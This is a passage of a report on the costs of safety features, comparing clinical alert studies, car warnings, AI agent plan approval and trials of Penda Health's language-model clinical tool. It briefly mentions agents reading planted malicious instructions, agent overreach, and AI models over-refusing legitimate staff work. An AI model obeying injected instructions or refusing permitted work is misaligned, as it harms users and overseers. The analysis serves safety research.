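Some buyers want safeguards. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of the bank Wells Fargo, says of Anthropic's new data system, "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them." Launch announcements rarely quote unhappy customers, but a bank does have to satisfy its regulators. Companies also cancel AI projects over security, so a tool that reassures them about it may win contracts that a less secure one would lose.

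Most of this evidence concerns features that protect the buyer, such as a bank's control over its own records. A bank gains almost nothing when its AI model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, yet its staff may lose time when the model mistakes their work for something dangerous. The Pentagon case is an extreme example, because the limits restricted people inside the department while protecting people outside it.

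Public ratings can make safety a selling point even when buyers would not have asked for it. Europe's crash-testing programme gave cars bonus points for good seat-belt reminders, which rewarded carmakers for adding them without forcing anyone to buy a car that had them. A similar score for AI tools would have to penalise useless warnings as well as missed dangers, or developers could raise their scores by blocking more.

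The moderation layer in Chai's companion app may have helped retention, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether a safety feature makes hospitals or companies more likely to buy a tool. A vendor could test this by offering one random group of prospective customers a tool with the feature and another group the same tool without it, at the same price.

### Models of a safety tax

Economists and AI researchers sometimes call the burden of making a system safer a safety tax. Users may bear it as lost time, money or function. In the simplest model, customers compare two tools and choose the more useful one. Suppose their current tool would save an employee 60 minutes a week without its safeguards, which take up 5 minutes, and a rival saves 50. Customers stay because the current tool still saves 55 minutes. If the rival improves to 57, they leave unless they value the protection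 at more than 2 minutes a week.

A developer with a large lead can therefore adopt safeguards that would lose customers for a developer in a close race. The model assumes that customers can switch tools without difficulty and know how useful each one is. Neither was true of the Pentagon, which needed months to replace Claude. When switching is hard, a developer can keep an unpopular safeguard for longer, but a careless developer can also keep customers who want a safer product.

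George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) assumes that buyers can't judge quality before they pay, so they offer only what an average product is worth, and sellers of better products withdraw. If hospitals can't tell an effective safeguard from one that only looks effective, they won't pay extra for the effective one. Independent testing would help, as long as buyers trusted the tests and the developer could not change the product afterwards.

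In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. The model assumes the race ends with a single winner, which fits hospital software poorly. A vendor that loses one contract can bid for the next, and a vendor that wins by removing safeguards can still lose the customer after a serious accident.

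## Design choices that keep protection in use

A developer facing close competition can more easily keep a safeguard that places little burden on users. Designers can reduce that burden by interrupting people less often, matching each interruption to the danger, or making mistakes easy to undo. Each choice works only if users put up with the safeguard and it still prevents harm. Most studies have tested only one of these two conditions.

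### Hard stops for the gravest cases

Severity tiers match the form of a warning to the danger. Software might block the worst drug combinations, show a soft stop, which the doctor can override, for moderate ones, and display a line of text for the rest. A doctor can then tell at a glance how seriously to take a warning.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one tiered its alerts by severity. Over a year, doctors there accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital.

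Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. The 100% was guaranteed, because those alerts were hard stops. The moderately severe alerts are a better comparison, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these with tiers and 10% without. Tiers may have made these warnings more credible, but the finding is correlational, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

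Tiered alerts fail when the top tier is full of false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Combining two kinds of blood thinner triggered almost half of the alerts. The software looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period and ignored patients' test results, so hard stops would have blocked many safe orders.

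Drug databases also differ in which interactions they rate as severe. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through several databases. One rated 343 potential interactions as major, and another rated 64. A hospital that blocked every "major" interaction would block more than five times as many with the first database as with the second. The hospital would do better to choose its hard stops one by one, and to keep each only if the alert is nearly always right and a short delay is safe. The near-hard stop on prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic did not meet the second condition, because the delays it caused were unsafe.

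### Removing low-value alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore turned off its warnings for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept those for severe ones. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of drug orders that set off any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance of warnings rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

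This rise could have happened without staff paying more attention. Among orders with only one warning, they accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction warnings (2.1%) in the five months before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) in the five months after. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise.

The hospital had also hoped staff would heed its other warnings more, but acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly. The change spared staff thousands of interruptions, but it also led to about 220 fewer accepted interaction warnings, and nobody checked whether any of those had protected a patient.

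A randomised trial in intensive care gives stronger evidence, because it measured which drugs patients received. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, in which units switched in stages to alerts covering only interactions that matter in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that, among 9,887 patients, the change cut the number of high-risk drug combinations administered to patients by 12% to 14%. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly.

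The trial is causal evidence that fewer warnings can protect patients better. It probably did better than Bayview partly because its alerts were chosen for a particular setting, while Bayview relied on a commercial database's severity labels.

### Asking for a reason

Requiring users to explain an override adds safety friction, but systems that do so seem to work better. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) compared 162 randomised trials. It counted a system as successful if it significantly improved care or patients' health on the trial's main measures. Systems that required a reason had 11.23 times the odds of success of those that didn't (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72). If half of the systems without this requirement succeeded, about 92% of those with it would succeed, with a range of 66% to 98% across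 the confidence interval.

The finding is correlational, because the systems differed in many other ways. For example, a team that makes doctors justify an override may have chosen advice it was especially sure of. In Strom's first trial, which randomised clinicians, an alert that asked for a reason did no better than a passive one.

Roshanov and colleagues also warn that a doctor may accept bad advice just to avoid explaining a refusal. The acceptance rate would then rise while care got worse.

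Poor lists of reasons weaken the requirement further. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found 177 different reasons across ten American sites. One site offered three and another 100, and many sites included reasons unrelated to drug interactions.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports the reasons doctors at a Saudi hospital gave for overriding alerts. The most common reason was that they would monitor the patient (33%), and another 27.1% of reasons were that they would adjust the dose. Software could offer to order the blood test as soon as a doctor chooses "will monitor". This would add one click for the doctor and let the hospital see whether the monitoring took place.

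### Warnings that drivers switch off

Car settings show which warnings people reject when they have a choice. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, checked these settings in cars brought to dealerships for servicing. In a study of Hondas published in 2016, only about a third had the lane-departure warning on, but nearly all had the forward-collision warning on. Soon afterwards, a larger study of several makes found lane systems on in about half of the cars and front crash prevention on in more than 90%.

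The same owners kept collision warnings and rejected lane warnings, so a general dislike of safety features can't explain this. A lane warning goes off whenever a driver crosses a line without signalling, which many people do deliberately on an empty road. Collision warnings are rarer and harder to dismiss as pointless.

The form of the warning may matter too. In the larger study, owners were more likely to leave a lane system on if it vibrated the steering wheel or seat than if it beeped. Passengers can hear a beep, but usually only the driver feels a vibration. This comparison is correlational, since manufacturers' systems also differ in how often they warn. The settings also don't show whether drivers respond to the warnings they leave on.

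### Approving a plan and undoing mistakes

An AI agent can ask the user to approve a whole plan that lists the files it will change and the services it will contact. The user then answers one question instead of fifty and can see how the steps fit together. The ordinary prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues lacked that kind of context.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to review either a plan or its separate steps. The closest evidence is Yan's study, which is discouraging because people who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who judged each action.

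A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. A user may approve "tidy the test folder" without knowing that the folder contains the only copy of a customer's records. The agent may also read malicious instructions after the user has approved the plan. The software needs to enforce the plan's limits and ask the user again before the agent goes beyond them. Those limits must be loose enough to avoid a return to constant prompts, but tight enough that approval doesn't cover almost anything. An automated check can catch some of what the user misses, as it did with Anthropic's planted commands.

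Making actions reversible can remove the need for many approvals. If the software saves a copy of every file before the agent changes it, the user can let the agent edit freely and restore a file when something goes wrong. Approving 200 edits at five seconds each would take about 17 minutes. If one edit is bad and restoring the file takes two minutes, undoing it is much faster, provided the user notices the mistake.

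Many bad edits are hard to notice, and some actions can't be undone. Nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it to a stranger. Approval steps are most useful for actions like these and for any that would delete saved copies. In medicine, a doctor can cancel a drug order only before the patient takes the drug.

### Emergency exceptions with later review

Some patients can't wait while a doctor looks for someone to lift a hard stop. An emergency exception lets the doctor continue at once, and a colleague checks the decision afterwards. In the warfarin trial, this might have spared four patients a delay, but some clinicians would also have used it to continue with a dangerous combination.

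Later review can catch some of those orders, but it protects the patient only if a pharmacist reaches the order before it does harm. At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, pharmacists reviewed overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one in 40 reviewed overrides led to an accepted recommendation.

Exceptions fail when they become routine, as they did at the Norwegian hospitals. A hospital could set a limit on exceptions in advance, perhaps 2% of cases, above which it has to change either the rule or the exception. It could also send reviewers only the most unusual cases, as the pilot in Oslo did.

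### Penda Health's two versions

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, combined several of these ideas. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's safety tool, AI Consult, sends visit details without the patient's identity to an OpenAI language model, which looks for mistakes and suggests improvements.

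In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button and choose the kind of advice they wanted. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Their data end in October 2024, before the redesign, although their paper appeared after the first study of the redesigned tool.

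Clinicians often skipped the button when a case looked familiar or they felt confident. Obong'o and colleagues see overconfidence as a problem for any tool that responds only on request, because people don't ask for help with mistakes they haven't noticed. Users rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, so clinicians could like the tool and still not use it in most visits.

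More use would have brought risks as well as benefits. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the longest form of advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits, but it included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115, and clinicians adopted 67 of those at least partly. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

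Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, while the later review found that 7.8% of responses were potentially harmful. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of advice.

Penda introduced the second version in January 2025. It checks the record in the background whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red warning is a soft stop. It opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

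*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several adjustments Penda had to make. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red for missing vital signs. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

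Penda then gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the warnings without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active rollout began |
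|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reductions after the first month are causal evidence that the tool improved what clinicians recorded. About 7 fewer visits in every 100 had a treatment error. However, the physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, so the results are vendor-reported.

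At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also rewritten the model's instructions and fixed slow responses during the first month. Before these fixes, red warnings were not always visible. In one case from that month, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant who later died, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning. Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings is also risky, because they can clear a warning by rewording the note without changing the treatment.

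The next trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), offered clinicians no extra incentives. It randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, meaning no effect. The tool improved clinical notes, and reviewers found no sign that it had harmed patients.

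The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4%. Because the checks ran in the background, clinicians no longer had to ask for advice, but many still didn't act on good advice.

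The tool's effect on visit length is uncertain. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, while in the later trial it took 11 minutes in both groups. Neither study can show whether the friction makes clinicians stop using the tool, because the checks are part of the record system and clinicians can hardly avoid them.

Designing a tool with its users, as Penda did, doesn't guarantee that they will use it. *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool* (Mann, Hess and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team adapted a successful American tool that helps clinicians decide when a respiratory infection needs antibiotics, testing it repeatedly with clinicians before launch. Clinicians had used the original 68% of the times it was offered, but after six months they used the new one 17% of the time at one health system and 5% at the other. The team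 made further changes in response to complaints, but after a year use was 14% and 4%. Some clinicians had never had training, and others said they already knew the criteria.

### How to test a safeguard

To find out what one safeguard contributes, researchers need to compare two versions of a tool that differ only in that safeguard. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* collected such comparisons for decision support.

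The trial should randomise users, not individual warnings. If each warning were randomised, every user would see both versions, and nobody could tell which one had made a person stop using the tool. For the control group, the software can record warnings without showing them, as Penda's shadow mode did, so that researchers can compare how both groups acted in the same situations.

The trial should record five things together:

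- harm, including harm from work that users do after leaving the tool
- overrides, with expert review of a sample to see how many were right
- bypasses, through direct observation as well as logs
- departures, counted on a date fixed in advance and several months after launch
- use of each fallback option

Suppose two groups each do 10,000 tasks, one with the safeguard and one without, and the safeguard raises the share of tasks done outside the tool from 10% to 15%. Tasks done with the tool cause 3 harms per 1,000 without the safeguard and 2 per 1,000 with it, while tasks done outside the tool cause 20 per 1,000.

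| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harms inside the tool | 27 in 9,000 tasks | 17 in 8,500 tasks |
| Harms on the fallback | 20 in 1,000 tasks | 30 in 1,500 tasks |
| Total harms | 47 | 47 |

The tool's own records would show a third fewer harms per task, even though the safeguard had prevented none overall. This is the break-even point from the earlier rule. SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a summary of a review of 108 studies, describes the typical benefit of decision support as small to moderate, so real safeguards may have little margin.

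Detecting such departures takes many users. Suppose 10% of users abandon the tool without the safeguard and 15% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680 users.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With about 50 clinicians in each group, as in the later Penda trial, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 32%. The trial's thousands of patients don't make a smaller rise detectable, because clinicians decide whether to abandon the tool.

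Randomising whole wards stops colleagues in different groups from influencing each other, but it requires more users, because those on the same ward tend to behave alike. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users per ward and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 users per ward and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 1,330 users on 67 wards.

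A hospital that wants every ward to get the safeguard eventually can introduce it to the wards in random order. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a trial that did this with a sepsis alert on 45 wards. The alert was hidden on all the wards at first, and every two months it became visible on five more.

Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions. A smaller trial can still measure departures and common errors, but it can't show that a safeguard is harmless. Researchers should agree in advance when to stop a trial, counting both the delays a safeguard causes and the errors it prevents.
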